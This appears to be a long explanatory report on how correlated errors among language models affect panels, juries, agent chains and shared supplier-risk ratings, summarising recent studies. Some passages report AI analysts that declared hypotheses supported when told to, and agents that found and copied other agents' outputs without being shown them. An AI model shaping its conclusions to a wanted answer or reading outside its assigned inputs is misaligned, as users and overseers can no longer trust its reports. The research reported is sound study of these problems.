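| 2 | B and C | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | A and B | C |

In both groups, every model is wrong on two questions and every pair is wrong together on one. This is what we would expect if the models' errors were independent, so all the correlations are 0 and each group has three effective votes. But the all-wrong rate is 0 in the first group and 25% in the second, while the majority is right on only one question in the first and on three in the second. So when the all-wrong rate is low, at least one model is usually right, but the majority may still be wrong.

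Josef Chen proves the general result for any group of three or more models. On MATH-500, a standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted that every model would be wrong on 2.3% of problems, less than half the real rate. The gap was small for small groups and grew as models were added. A few problems that no model can solve would produce this pattern, because adding models makes other joint failures rarer but leaves those problems unsolved.

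The answer format also affects how often every model is wrong. Josef Chen put 79 graduate-level science questions to the models twice, first with answer options and then without. With options, at least one model got each question right. Without them, every model was wrong on ten questions, or 12.7%. Guessing explains much of the difference, because if twenty models guess at random among four options, there is about a 99.7% chance that at least one is right. A panel of AI judges graded the written answers, and strict grading may account for some of the ten.

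Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found a similar gap between formats. The best of 15 models scored 0.905 on multiple-choice questions, but no model scored above 0.45 for correctness on written answers. The two formats used different questions and scoring, so this is weaker evidence than Josef Chen's. Still, a firm whose analysts need written findings shouldn't rely on error rates from multiple-choice tests.

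Getting close to the ceiling is hard. On an easier mix of questions, Josef Chen tested four routers that predicted from a question's wording which of 15 models would answer it best. None did appreciably better than always using the single best model. One router, a language model given a description of each model's strengths, chose the same model for every question.

The ceiling applies only to choosing among existing answers. A system that finds new evidence, or writes a new answer after reading the others, can exceed it. For a supplier rating, searching one more register may therefore help more than adding a 68th model.

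### A jury that solves the problem itself

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, reports much better results from combining models. For each problem, the model Qwen3-235B wrote twelve candidate solutions, and Liu compared three ways of choosing one:

- take the answer that occurs most often among the twelve;
- have a single model score each candidate from 0 to 10 and take the highest;
- have four models from different families solve the problem once each, without seeing the candidates, and take the candidate that matches most of them.

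Liu calls the four models a jury. The results on four of the seven benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Problems | Most frequent answer | Model's own scores | Jury | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-2024 (school mathematics contest) | 30 | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench (harder contest problems) | 674 | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
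| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 198 | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |

On AIME-2024, the jury chose a correct answer whenever at least one of the twelve candidates was correct. The test has only 30 problems, so the jury's 20-point gain amounts to six problems, but it also gained 7 points on the much larger OlympiadBench. On GPQA, its lead over choosing the most frequent answer could be due to chance.

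Part of the gain probably came from adding stronger models. A simple vote among the four jurors scored 70% on AIME-2024, well above what Qwen could reach with its best candidates, and removing Qwen from the jury raised the score to about 77%. To isolate the effect of variety, Liu compared juries with repeated samples from one model at the same average accuracy. The juries still scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME-2024, a small benchmark, but on AIME-2025 and GPQA the difference ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

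### The shared-error floor

A jury cannot warn of an error when every member gives the same wrong answer. Liu calls the rate at which this happens the *shared-error floor* and derives a formula for it. Let *a* be the average accuracy of the *M* models, *ρ* the correlation of their errors, and *s* the probability that a model that is wrong gives the most popular wrong answer. With *k* = 1/*ρ* − 1, the floor is

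*s*^*M* × the product of ((1 − *a*)*k* + *j*) / (*k* + *j*) for *j* = 0, 1, …, *M* − 1.

The product is the probability that all *M* models are wrong, and *s*^*M* is the probability that they all give the same wrong answer if they are all wrong. For example, if four models are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, *k* is 1.5 and the product is 0.3/1.5 × 1.3/2.5 × 2.3/3.5 × 3.3/4.5, or 5.0%. The floor is 0.3% if half of the wrong answers are the popular one, and 3.3% if 90% are. With only two possible answers, *s* is 1 and the floor is the full 5.0%. A firm that asks for the debt ratio as well as the rating lowers *s* without changing the models.

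Liu measured a floor of 0 on both AIME sets, 0.4% on MATH-500 and 3.0% on GPQA. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and slips in a long calculation lead to different wrong answers. In science, a model can calculate correctly from a wrong convention, and other models may have learnt the same convention. On one GPQA problem, all four jurors gave an energy per mole where the answer key had it per gram. On another, all four counted a particle's revolutions in an accelerator the same way and got 2,500 instead of 3,536.

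This contrast is less clear than it looks. The two AIME sets have only 60 problems in total, so finding no shared errors is compatible with a floor of up to about 5%. OlympiadBench is also competition mathematics, and its floor was 4.0%, higher than GPQA's. On GPQA, the four jurors were marked as agreeing on a wrong answer six times, but Liu found that two of these answers were correct and differed from the key only in wording. The energy error might also not have occurred if the question had specified the unit. The floor was highest, at 14.3%, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test with ten options per question, where models often chose the same wrong option.

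Even if models agree on a wrong answer to only a small share of all questions, their agreement can be unreliable when they rarely agree at all. On GPQA, all four jurors gave the same answer to about 26 of the 198 questions, and six of those shared answers were wrong. Those six are 3.0% of all the questions but 23% of the ones the jurors agreed on. On MATH-500, the jurors agreed on 85% of the problems and were right on 99.5% of those.

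### Why the experiments disagree

Kohli's panel gained almost nothing from nine models, while Liu's gained 20 points from four. Much of the difference comes from what each panel was up against:

| Experiment | Answers came from | Compared with | Gain from the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, four sets of questions | Two or three labels | The best single judge | +0.2 to −6.5 points |
| Josef Chen, every trio from 15 models | Mostly options or numbers | The best of the three | −2 points on easier questions, −10 on harder ones |
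| Josef Chen, models of similar accuracy | Options | Repeated samples from the best model | +2.7 points |
| Liu, AIME-2024 | Whole numbers up to 999 | Repeated samples from one model | +20 points |

A majority of weaker models can outvote a strong one, so a panel is often less accurate than its best member. It tends to compare better with an average member or with one model asked repeatedly. Liu acknowledges that the jury does not outperform its strongest member when the jurors are very unequal. But to use the best model instead, a firm must know which model is best on its own cases, which it can learn only from cases with known answers.

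Models that solve a problem can reach different wrong answers, and their disagreement then reveals the errors. A model that judges a finished answer can only accept or reject it, so two judges that are both wrong about it always agree. Seeing the answer may also influence the judge. In Liu's experiment, scoring the candidates did worse than counting them on most benchmarks, but the comparison favours counting because it used four models to solve each problem and only one to score the candidates.

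A firm that already has a rating needs to know whether agreement among models separates right ratings from wrong ones, more than whether a panel beats the best model. In both experiments it did, even where voting added nothing to accuracy. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, and when they were not, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. If the judges had erred independently, their unanimous answers would have been right more than 99.9% of the time, so their unanimity is weaker evidence than it would be from independent judges.

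### Too much agreement, compared with what?

All these measures of correlation compare the models with an assumed baseline for how independent models would behave. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that the choice of baseline can change the result.

Suppose two models always rate the easy 80% of suppliers correctly. On the other 20%, each model is wrong half the time, independently of the other. Each model's overall error rate is then 10%, and both are wrong on 5% of suppliers. A baseline that uses only the overall error rates predicts 1%, and the correlation between the models' errors is 0.44. A baseline that also accounts for difficulty predicts 5%, so the models agree no more than expected.

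Jo and colleagues applied this idea to the two leaderboards Kim and colleagues had used. They fitted a model from educational testing in which the chance of a correct response depends on the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty. Once they allowed for difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative.

That does not prove the models are independent, because the researchers estimated difficulty from the same models' answers. If every model has learnt the same false fact, a question about it will look difficult, and the shared mistake will be attributed to that difficulty. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess correlation. The correlation among OpenAI's models appeared as they added other companies' models. They conclude that the HELM data cannot show whether the models share mistakes beyond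 what difficulty explains. On the second leaderboard, models clustered more by developer and family than by skill, which is better evidence of shared mistakes.

Kohli partly avoids this problem by using human disagreement about each item to measure how hard it was. The models' shared mistakes cannot affect this measure, though it may be a poor guide to what models find hard. It explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the independent prediction.

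The baseline doesn't affect how many wrong ratings reach the firm. In the example above, the second model misses half of the first one's errors whether the cause is difficulty or shared training, but the remedy depends on the cause. If some suppliers are hard to rate because their accounts are vague, they will be hard for another model family too, and the firm needs better evidence. If the two models learnt the same false claim, a model with different training might correct it.

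### Measuring independence on one's own cases

A published correlation comes from other questions and other models, so a firm should measure the correlation for its own. Kohli found that the estimate of effective votes settled after about 200 labelled items, but each judge was wrong on about a third of items and so made about 65 errors in 200. A service with a 2% error rate makes about four errors in 200 ratings, so the firm would have to label more than 3,000 randomly sampled ratings to collect 65.

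It is cheaper to run the second system on ratings that later events proved wrong, as when estimating *d*, the share of errors that a check catches, and then on a sample of correct ratings. Let *q* be the share of the service's errors that the second system repeats, which is 1 − *d*, and let *f* again be the share of correct ratings that it contradicts. When the two systems agree,

odds that the rating is wrong = odds before the check × *q* / (1 − *f*).

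When errors and false alarms are both rare, the error rate after an agreement is roughly the old error rate multiplied by *q*. For the supplier-risk service and a second model that is also wrong 2% of the time, the results are:

| Service's errors that the second model repeats | Agreements a month | Wrong ratings among them | Error rate after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 9,608 | 4 | 0.04% |
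| 20% | 9,680 | 40 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 9,800 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 80% | 9,920 | 160 | 1.6% |

If the second model repeats 50 of 100 known errors, it probably repeats between 40% and 60% of all the first model's errors, and agreement between the two lowers the chance of error from 2% to between 0.8% and 1.2%. If it repeats none of the 100, it could still repeat as many as 3% of all errors. The firm could claim an error rate below about 0.06% after an agreement, but not zero.

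With several extra models, the firm should count the errors that all of them repeat instead of multiplying the shares that each repeats. Suppose three models each repeat half of the known errors. Multiplying gives 12.5% as the share that all three repeat, but the real figure could be anything from 0 to 50%. If they all repeat 30 of the 100, the error rate when all the models agree is about 0.6%. No way of choosing among the four ratings will correct those 30 errors, which is the limit Josef Chen describes. Before paying for a fifth model, the firm can test whether it gets any of the 30 right.

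The firm should also count repeated errors separately for each kind of supplier. A second model might repeat 20% of the first model's errors on large listed companies and 70% of those on small private ones. The overall figure would then overstate the value of agreement for the private companies, and it would change with the mix of suppliers. Splitting the cases by a feature the firm can observe in advance, such as size, also avoids using the models' own mistakes to define which cases are difficult.

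The known errors are probably not typical. A firm discovers an error when a supplier fails or another source contradicts the rating, but it may never discover an error that every available source supports, in which case the measured *q* will be too low. The labels must also come from outside the models. Kohli avoided a newer benchmark because some of its "correct" answers were the consensus of GPT-4o and Claude, which would have hidden any mistake the two shared.

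Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for shared errors that needs no labels. The firm asks both systems, in separate sessions, whether a supplier's debts are below 70% of its assets and whether they are 70% or more. Exactly one of these claims is true, so if both systems accept both claims, they must share an error. In three of the researchers' datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check could prove, without labels, that at least 2% to 11% were. It misses every case in which both systems consistently give the same wrong answer, so a clean result is little evidence that they are independent. Any shared errors it does find are enough to show that the systems' agreement is weaker evidence than the firm had assumed.

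## Resolving disagreement between systems

When two systems given the same question reach different conclusions about a supplier (a *divergence*), one of them may be wrong. Both may also have given reasonable answers to a vague question, or one might answer differently if asked again. A firm that treats every divergence as an error will spend money correcting answers that were not wrong. If it instead settles every divergence by majority vote, it will sometimes reject the answer from the only system that read the right document.

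### Seven causes and a test for each

The right response depends on the cause:

| Cause | Test that identifies it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical noise | Answers still vary with random sampling switched off, but not on an engine that fixes the order of additions | Treat the case as a close one and look at the evidence |
| Random sampling | Repeated runs of one system give different answers | Take the majority of several runs and record the split |
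| Model version | The old and new versions differ on the same input, beyond their run-to-run variation | Fix the version, and re-rate open cases after an upgrade |
| Different data or date | The answers match once both systems have the same documents | Use the documents the question calls for, and date the conclusion |
| Underspecified question | The answers match once somebody supplies the missing definition | Whoever owns the question chooses the definition |
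| Defensible difference of method | The answer changes with a choice that competent reviewers would accept either way | Report the range, or choose the method before seeing results |
| Plain error | An answer contradicts a source or the arithmetic under every reasonable definition | Correct it and search for other cases with the same fault |

A firm can run these tests in a different order. It usually makes sense to compare the dates and figures behind the two answers first, because that costs almost nothing, and to pay for repeated runs only if the difference remains unexplained.

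Repeated runs of the same model show how much of a disagreement is due to chance. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), three models searched simulated data for signs that investment returns were predictable. Two runs of the same model on the same data reached different conclusions 12%, 15% or 20% of the time, depending on the model. A smaller model, Qwen3-32B, was much less consistent, and its three runs all agreed on only 15% of the samples that contained a weak real pattern.

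Suppose one system rates a supplier high-risk in a share *a* of its runs and another does so in a share *b*. A single run of each will disagree with probability *a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*). Two runs of the same system will disagree with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*) for the first system or 2*b*(1 − *b*) for the second. The disagreement between the systems exceeds the average disagreement within them by (*a* − *b*)². If the shares are 10% and 20%, the systems disagree 26% of the time, but their own inconsistency accounts for 25 of those 26 points. Both systems rate the supplier low-risk in most runs, and a firm would waste its time looking for a difference in their methods.

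Repeating the identical question does not show how much a model's answer depends on the wording. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) applies a technique that factories use to check measuring instruments. In the typical model set-up, run-to-run noise made up only about 10% of the variation in answers across different forms of the same moral question. The form of the question accounted for the rest. A model that gives a supplier the same rating ten times may therefore change it when a firm asks whether the supplier is "safe" rather than "risky".

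Changing the version of a model can also change its answers. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), several LLMs classified the same pairs of business models. OpenAI's versions gave similar answers, while Anthropic's and Google's differed significantly from one version to the next. A firm can't compare versions this way later if it doesn't record which one produced each rating.

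### Seven models reading the same companies

One disagreement can have several causes. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had models from seven companies score managers' answers to analysts' questions in 1,946 earnings calls held by listed companies. The models scored the answers on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk, using the same text, definitions and scales. On average, 34% of the variation in scores reflected differences between calls that the models agreed on. Another 33% arose because some models consistently scored higher than others, and 32% because models reacted differently to particular calls.

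Ranking the calls removes the effect of a model that always scores high. The average of the seven models gave reliable rankings on 10 of the 13 measures but reliable score levels on only 5. A rule such as "reject any supplier scoring above 0.7" depends on the score level, so it is more sensitive to the choice of model than a list of the ten riskiest suppliers.

In one call, Best Buy's managers discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model scored the political risk at 0.75 and Alibaba's scored it at 0.00. Both models' written justifications mentioned the tariffs, but the models applied different definitions of political risk. Rereading the transcript would not have shown which definition the user wanted.

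The models agreed least on another measure, even though its definition was exact. They had to count specific items such as names, dates and sums of money, then divide by the number of words in the text. Two models reported about a tenth of the true word count, and another reported more than double. Substituting the correct word counts raised the average correlation between the models' rankings from 0.23 to 0.47. Much of the remaining disagreement was about what counts as specific. One model typically found 12 items in a text and another found 100.

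Across the 21 pairs of models, Boustanifar and Mansouri found that those with closer training cut-off dates did not agree more. This suggests that the disagreement did not arise because some models' training data may have included how a company fared after its call. Stated confidence was not a sign of agreement either, since pairs of models that were both confident agreed slightly less than usual.

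### When every analysis is defensible

Analysts who make no mistakes can still reach opposite conclusions. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI analysts three datasets, each with a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. The hypotheses were that football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, that AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, and that people who watch more TV news have policy views closer to their stated ideology.

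Of 4,946 runs, 67% passed an audit by a separate AI reviewer that could see the code and its output. The runs that passed still reached different conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis, and on the TV-news question they even differed on the direction of the effect. They made different choices about, for example, which other variables to control for and how to combine survey years.

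The analysts' instructions also affected their conclusions. Those told to do whatever it took to find support for the hypothesis supported it in a larger share of runs than those told to be sceptical, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. The audit rejected 57% of the runs by analysts told to find support, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The difference was much smaller between analysts who merely expected the hypothesis to be true and those who expected it to be false. A firm that asks one system to "confirm that this supplier is safe" and another to "find any reason to reject it" may cause the same kind of disagreement.

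Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, traced the spread of results to individual choices. They gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data for one US fund and had each agent test six hypotheses, at a total cost of $1,558. On the hypothesis about trading volume, the typical agent that measured volume in dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, while the typical agent that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be true, because a higher share price raises the value of each trade. This choice explained 95% of the variance in the agents' estimates, so specifying which kind of volume was meant would resolve nearly all of the disagreement. That approach would not work for three of the six hypotheses, where no single choice explained more than about a fifth of the variance.

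Agents running the same model also tended to choose the same methods. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet used autocorrelation, while none of those running Claude Opus did. All 150 agents estimated trends with the same general method, and none used one that 58% of human teams had chosen in an earlier study of similar questions, though the wording of the instructions may have influenced the agents. The spread of AI answers can therefore understate how much competent analysts would disagree.

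### Comparing AI analysts with human teams

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on a question that 73 human teams had already studied: whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the humans', and Claude Code tried about three times as many analyses as a typical team.

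The researchers then told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. In 12 of its 20 runs with this instruction, the plan set no rule for what would count as support, and at least ten of those 12 declared the hypothesis supported. Codex's rate rose only from 15% to 25%, which could be chance. Two firms can likewise reach opposite verdicts from the same figures, so each should write down its decision rule before seeing them.

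Alizadeh and colleagues also had the agents reproduce 72 published results. With the original code, both agents matched essentially all of them. With only a description of the methods, they almost never matched exactly, although they got the direction and statistical significance right about 70–80% of the time. Many of the remaining differences came from choices that the published paper had not recorded, such as how to treat a value meaning "no answer" in the income data. If supplying a missing instruction makes the systems' answers converge, they disagreed because the question was incomplete.

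A firm can test its own definitions in the same way before a dispute arises, by giving the written rule to many fresh runs and measuring how much their results vary. Bertran and colleagues did this with the documented method of one human team from the referee study. The AI estimates clustered around the team's original result, so the details the team had left out made little difference.

Evidence conflicts on whether an analyst's beliefs affect the estimates when nobody asks for a particular result. In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, agents told to hold anti-immigration views produced the same average estimates as before. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) used the same survey and found a large effect. The gap between its pro- and anti-immigration agents was 72% of the gap between human researchers with such views. Each agent tried 100 analyses over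 ten rounds and reported one. The two groups' results were nearly identical at first, diverged as the agents explored, and diverged further when the agents chose what to report. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over every analysis an agent ran, which would hide any bias in that final choice.

Reviewers rarely found anything wrong with the reported analyses. An AI reviewer passed 86% of them, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they examined. To show how unusual an analysis is even if it contains no mistake, Miao and colleagues define an *m-value*. If *T* is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the defensible ones and *t* is the reported result, then

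*m* = 2 × the smaller of *P*(*T* ≤ *t*) and *P*(*T* ≥ *t*).

Suppose there are 200 acceptable ways to calculate a supplier's risk score, and only three give a score as low as the one a firm reported. Then *m* is 2 × 3/200, or 3%. The score may still be right, but the firm should be able to explain why it chose such an unusual method. The m-value depends on which analyses the agents try, and Gao and Xiao's results suggest the agents miss some.

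### Agreement reached by copying

One way to settle a disagreement is to let the systems read each other's work. Gao and Xiao tried this in two stages, first giving each agent written reviews of its report from other AI agents. Although 42% of agents changed what they measured, the spread of estimates changed by less than 11% on every hypothesis.

Each agent then read the five top-rated reports. Among agents that settled on the same kind of measure, the spread fell by 80–99%, but largely because agents imitated the reports. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a good argument for one measure, most of the switching should have been toward it.

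In Gao and Xiao's trial runs, agents that were not isolated found and copied other agents' outputs without being shown them. Hiding the first answer from a second system therefore means keeping it out of any folders, logs and shared memory that the second system can read.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured how much independence models lose when they debate. They had three copies of a small model answer a question, then either debate or reconsider it alone. When the copies initially disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left them unanimous at least 94% of the time. The three copies were then worth only 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that had reconsidered alone. Shorter debates improved accuracy by at most about one percentage point over a simple vote on the first answers. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage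 points more common than among copies that reconsidered alone.

The written arguments may not show what changed a model's answer. Batra and colleagues stopped models that had just read their peers' messages and found that about half to two-thirds of the eventual answer changes had occurred before the model wrote any reasoning. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that models that conformed to a majority still represented their original premise internally, so a panel's unanimous answers may overstate how much its models agree.

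Debate can still improve an answer. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found that when at least one peer had the right answer, agents that switched to a peer's answer corrected more errors than they introduced. But once the systems have shared their answers, their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right. A firm should record each system's first answer before any exchange, use the exchange to find out why the answers differ, and then check the disputed point against the source.

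Gao and Xiao propose a remedy that does not require the agents to agree. One agent lists the choices an analysis involves, a second rejects the invalid options before anyone has seen a result, a third runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth checks the code. Gao and Xiao applied this method to ten published papers at a median cost of $56 per paper. For one paper, all 216 valid analyses gave results in the same direction as the published finding, while for another, 78% of the 108 informative analyses gave results in the opposite direction.

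A model from a second company repeated the whole procedure and reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. Three of the four disagreements were about which statistical test should decide significance, not about the estimates. Listing every choice makes a disagreement easier to understand, but someone may still have to settle it.

### Two firms and one supplier

Suppose two of the 200 firms re-derive the rating of a supplier with assets of $100 million. Firm A's system finds debts of $64 million and rates the supplier low-risk. Firm B's system finds debts of $82 million and rates it high-risk. Both firms use the earlier definition of low risk, which limits debts to 70% of assets in the latest audited accounts. The public registers contain nothing against the supplier, so the dispute is about the debts.

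The firms first check the dates of the accounts. Firm B's system read last year's accounts, but the definition calls for the latest ones. When the system reads the latest accounts, which show the same total assets, it finds debts of $76 million.

They then compare the two lists of debts line by line. Firm B's list also includes a $4 million loan, mentioned only in a note to the accounts, and $8 million of future lease payments. The loan is a debt under any reasonable definition, and the quoted line proves that it exists, so Firm A's system was wrong to omit it. Firm A re-runs the same version of its model four times for $6 and finds the loan in three of the four runs. The omission was partly chance, so in future Firm A can combine the debts found in several runs, checking each against its quoted line. Its corrected total is $68 million, which is still low-risk.

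To test the leases, the firms tell both systems to count them and then tell both to leave them out:

| Stage | Firm A: debts as a share of assets | Firm B: debts as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 64% | 82% |
| Both use the latest accounts | 64% | 76% |
| Firm A adds the missing loan | 68% | 76% |
| Both count leases | 76% | 76% |
| Both leave leases out | 68% | 68% |

The systems agree whenever the instruction is clear, so the remaining disagreement came from the definition of debt, which didn't specify whether to include leases. Asking five more models would only show how many of them count leases as debt by default.

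The firms have to decide what the 70% limit is for. If they had derived it from past supplier failures, they would need to calculate the ratio the same way it was calculated for those suppliers. They didn't, and the limit is meant to catch suppliers that may be unable to meet their fixed payments. A supplier that can't pay its factory rent is in much the same trouble as one that can't repay a bank, so the firms decide to count leases. With leases included, the supplier is high-risk, and Firm A holds back its order until it has found a second source.

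Someone other than the buyer waiting to place that order should make this choice, preferably without knowing which suppliers it will affect. Otherwise the firms may choose the definition that gives the verdict they want, much as Claude Code did when its plans set no rule. The service then adds a sentence about leases to the definition and re-rates every supplier whose verdict depends on it.

The nine extra runs cost $13.50. Paying an analyst $20 to compare the lists brings the cost of resolving the dispute to about $34, and the new sentence should prevent the same dispute about other suppliers.

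### One answer or several

Some disagreements survive every test, and consumers must receive either a single official answer or the competing ones. The strongest reason for a single answer is equal treatment. The Supreme Court of Virginia permanently removed a judge who had decided a child custody case by tossing a coin. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) use this case to show what is wrong with an AI system that answers the same legal question differently from one run to the next.

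In one study, three models each answered 500 hard legal questions 20 times, with random sampling switched off as far as the providers allowed. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. If a court had relied on one of these models, the winner of some cases would have depended on which run the court used. The models date from 2024, so current ones may have different rates. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) also urges caution about using language models to interpret the ordinary meaning of words in legal disputes.

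A single answer also lets people coordinate. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) gives company policies, warranty cover and financial disclosures as examples of information that should be the same for everyone, however they phrase the question. If a customer and a repair shop get different answers about a warranty, neither knows who has to pay. Appeals need a fixed answer too. A doctor whose request is refused by Medicare's pilot can challenge a specific decision with a tracking number, which would be harder if each system involved gave its own answer.

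But a consistent answer can be arbitrary. Claude 3.5 gave contradictory answers far less often than GPT-4o, but it matched the real court's decision about as often, 53% of the time compared with 54%. If an agency ran a model once and applied the result to everyone, it would treat people alike, but it would also hide how easily the model could have given the opposite answer.

In many of these cases neither answer was a mistake. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took their questions from appeals that had divided the judges two to one. A legal expert who read pairs of opposing answers from the same model found no unsound analysis in any of them; the answers differed only in the weight given to each argument. *Caveat Lector* (2024), an article on language models in legal practice, also points out that when a question allows several legal approaches, more than one answer may be viable. A lawyer preparing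 a case would want to see the opposing answers.

Disagreement is also worth showing when consumers have different amounts at stake, because a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" can mislead some of them. Suppose a supplier still has a 10% chance of failing after every test has been run, and avoiding it costs a firm $100. A firm that would lose $400 if the supplier failed should place the order, because its expected loss is $40, but a firm that would lose $40,000 should avoid the supplier, because its expected loss is $4,000.

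A drawback of showing several answers is that people can pick the one they like. Bertran and colleagues warn that selective reporting becomes easy when defensible analyses take little effort to produce, and a manager who wants to place an order can likewise choose the more favorable of two ratings. A firm that receives competing answers therefore still needs to set its own rule in advance for acting on them.

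A single answer suits decisions that bind people or that several parties must act on together, such as benefit claims, permits, warranty terms and court judgments. When a conclusion feeds into someone else's judgement, as research findings, forecasts and risk assessments do, it is more useful to show the disagreement. Appeals courts do both by issuing a majority judgment that binds the parties and publishing the dissent, which anyone can later use to argue that the majority was wrong. The supplier service can do the same by publishing "high-risk, debts at 76% of assets" as the official rating and adding that the figure is 68% without leases.

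## How one upstream error reaches many consumers

When 200 firms rely on the same rating, an error in it reaches all of them, and because their answers always match, they have no disagreement to investigate. Two firms that derive their own ratings can notice when they disagree and trace the difference to a missing loan.

### The same average with a different spread

Sharing a rating leaves the average at four wrong firms per supplier, but all 200 firms are wrong about the same 2% of suppliers. If the firms instead make independent errors, between one and seven of them are wrong about any given supplier in 93% of cases. Among 10,000 suppliers, the one misjudged by the most firms would probably be misjudged by about 13.

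The usual measure of this spread is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. For *n* firms with error rate *p*, where every pair of firms has error correlation *ρ*, the variance of the number in error is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

The bracket is the same factor that reduces a panel's effective number of votes. With 200 firms, even a small correlation makes it large:

| Correlation between firms' errors | Expected firms in error | Standard deviation |
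|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4 | 2.0 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 6.6 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 17.8 |
| 1 (one shared rating) | 4 | 28 |

Adding firms does not solve the problem. If errors are independent, the standard deviation of the *share* of firms in error falls towards zero as the number of firms grows, but with a correlation of 0.4 it never falls below 8.9%. Dividing the firms equally among several services helps if the services' errors are independent. Two equally accurate services would cut the standard deviation of the number of firms in error from 28 to about 20, and ten would cut it to about 9.

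### When the spread matters

If each firm loses $400 when its rating is wrong, whatever happens to the other firms, the expected total loss is $1,600 per supplier no matter how correlated the errors are. An insurer covering thousands of unrelated suppliers could ignore the spread of losses and try only to lower the error rate.

The spread matters when simultaneous errors make one another worse. Suppose that firms that mistakenly relied on a failed supplier all need the same emergency stock, and each firm's loss rises by $10 for every firm in that position, itself included. If *X* firms are wrong, together they lose 400*X* + 10*X*² dollars. The expected loss is then about $1,800 per supplier with independent errors, $4,920 with a correlation of 0.4 and $9,600 with one shared rating. Simultaneous errors can also hurt suppliers, since a sound supplier can survive if four customers wrongly drop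 it but probably not if all 200 do.

Sometimes shared errors are safer. Suppose the firms use a common payment network, and a dangerous supplier can infect the whole network if any one firm connects it. If each of the 200 firms independently misses 2% of dangerous suppliers, the chance that at least one firm lets in a given dangerous supplier is 98%. If they all rely on one shared rating that misses 2%, the chance is 2%. A regulator therefore needs to know whether the first mistake does most of the harm or the harm grows faster than the number of firms in error.

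### Following an error along a chain

The service may itself have inherited the error. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tested a chain of four agents that wrote reports from company filings. The researcher agent extracted figures, the analyst calculated changes and ratios, the writer turned them into prose, and the reviewer checked the prose for consistency. Each agent after the researcher saw only the previous agent's text.

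In one example, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, the writer blames the rise on supply-chain disruption, and the reviewer approves the result, calling it well reasoned. The report then contains a false number, a false trend and a false explanation.

Singh and Pawar planted 346 such errors after the first step. With no checks, 60.7% remained in the final report. When GPT-4o judged plausibility without the filings, it flagged 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the reviewer's. Automatically checking the figures after each step reduced the share of errors reaching the final report to 16.2%, while one check at the end left it at 58.4%.

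The experiment exaggerates the advantage of checking early, because the final check could flag errors but not get them corrected. In a separate test, a similar automatic check found 67.1% of the errors in the final text. Even so, the first check was clearly the most valuable. It caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%. If the three had missed errors independently, about 11% would have got past them all, instead of 23%. Similar checks repeated along a chain therefore tend to miss the same errors, as similar models on a panel do.

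The later agents in that chain could not look anything up. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead gave the receiving agent its own evidence and compared its answers with and without another agent's message. The message overturned 297 (11.1%) of the 2,667 answers the receiver got right alone. The highest rate for any pairing of model and task was 32%. About nine in ten of the overturned answers followed a wrong message, so the rate for wrong messages alone is higher than 11.1%. In 77 of 82 cases that Gong and colleagues examined, the receiver had copied the message's wrong answer exactly.

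Several obvious precautions failed. Labelling the message as unverified tool output made no detectable difference, and telling the receiver to put its evidence first did not reduce the errors. Letting the receiver answer before it saw the message did not help either. This is another reason for a firm to record its own system's first answer before showing that system the service's rating.

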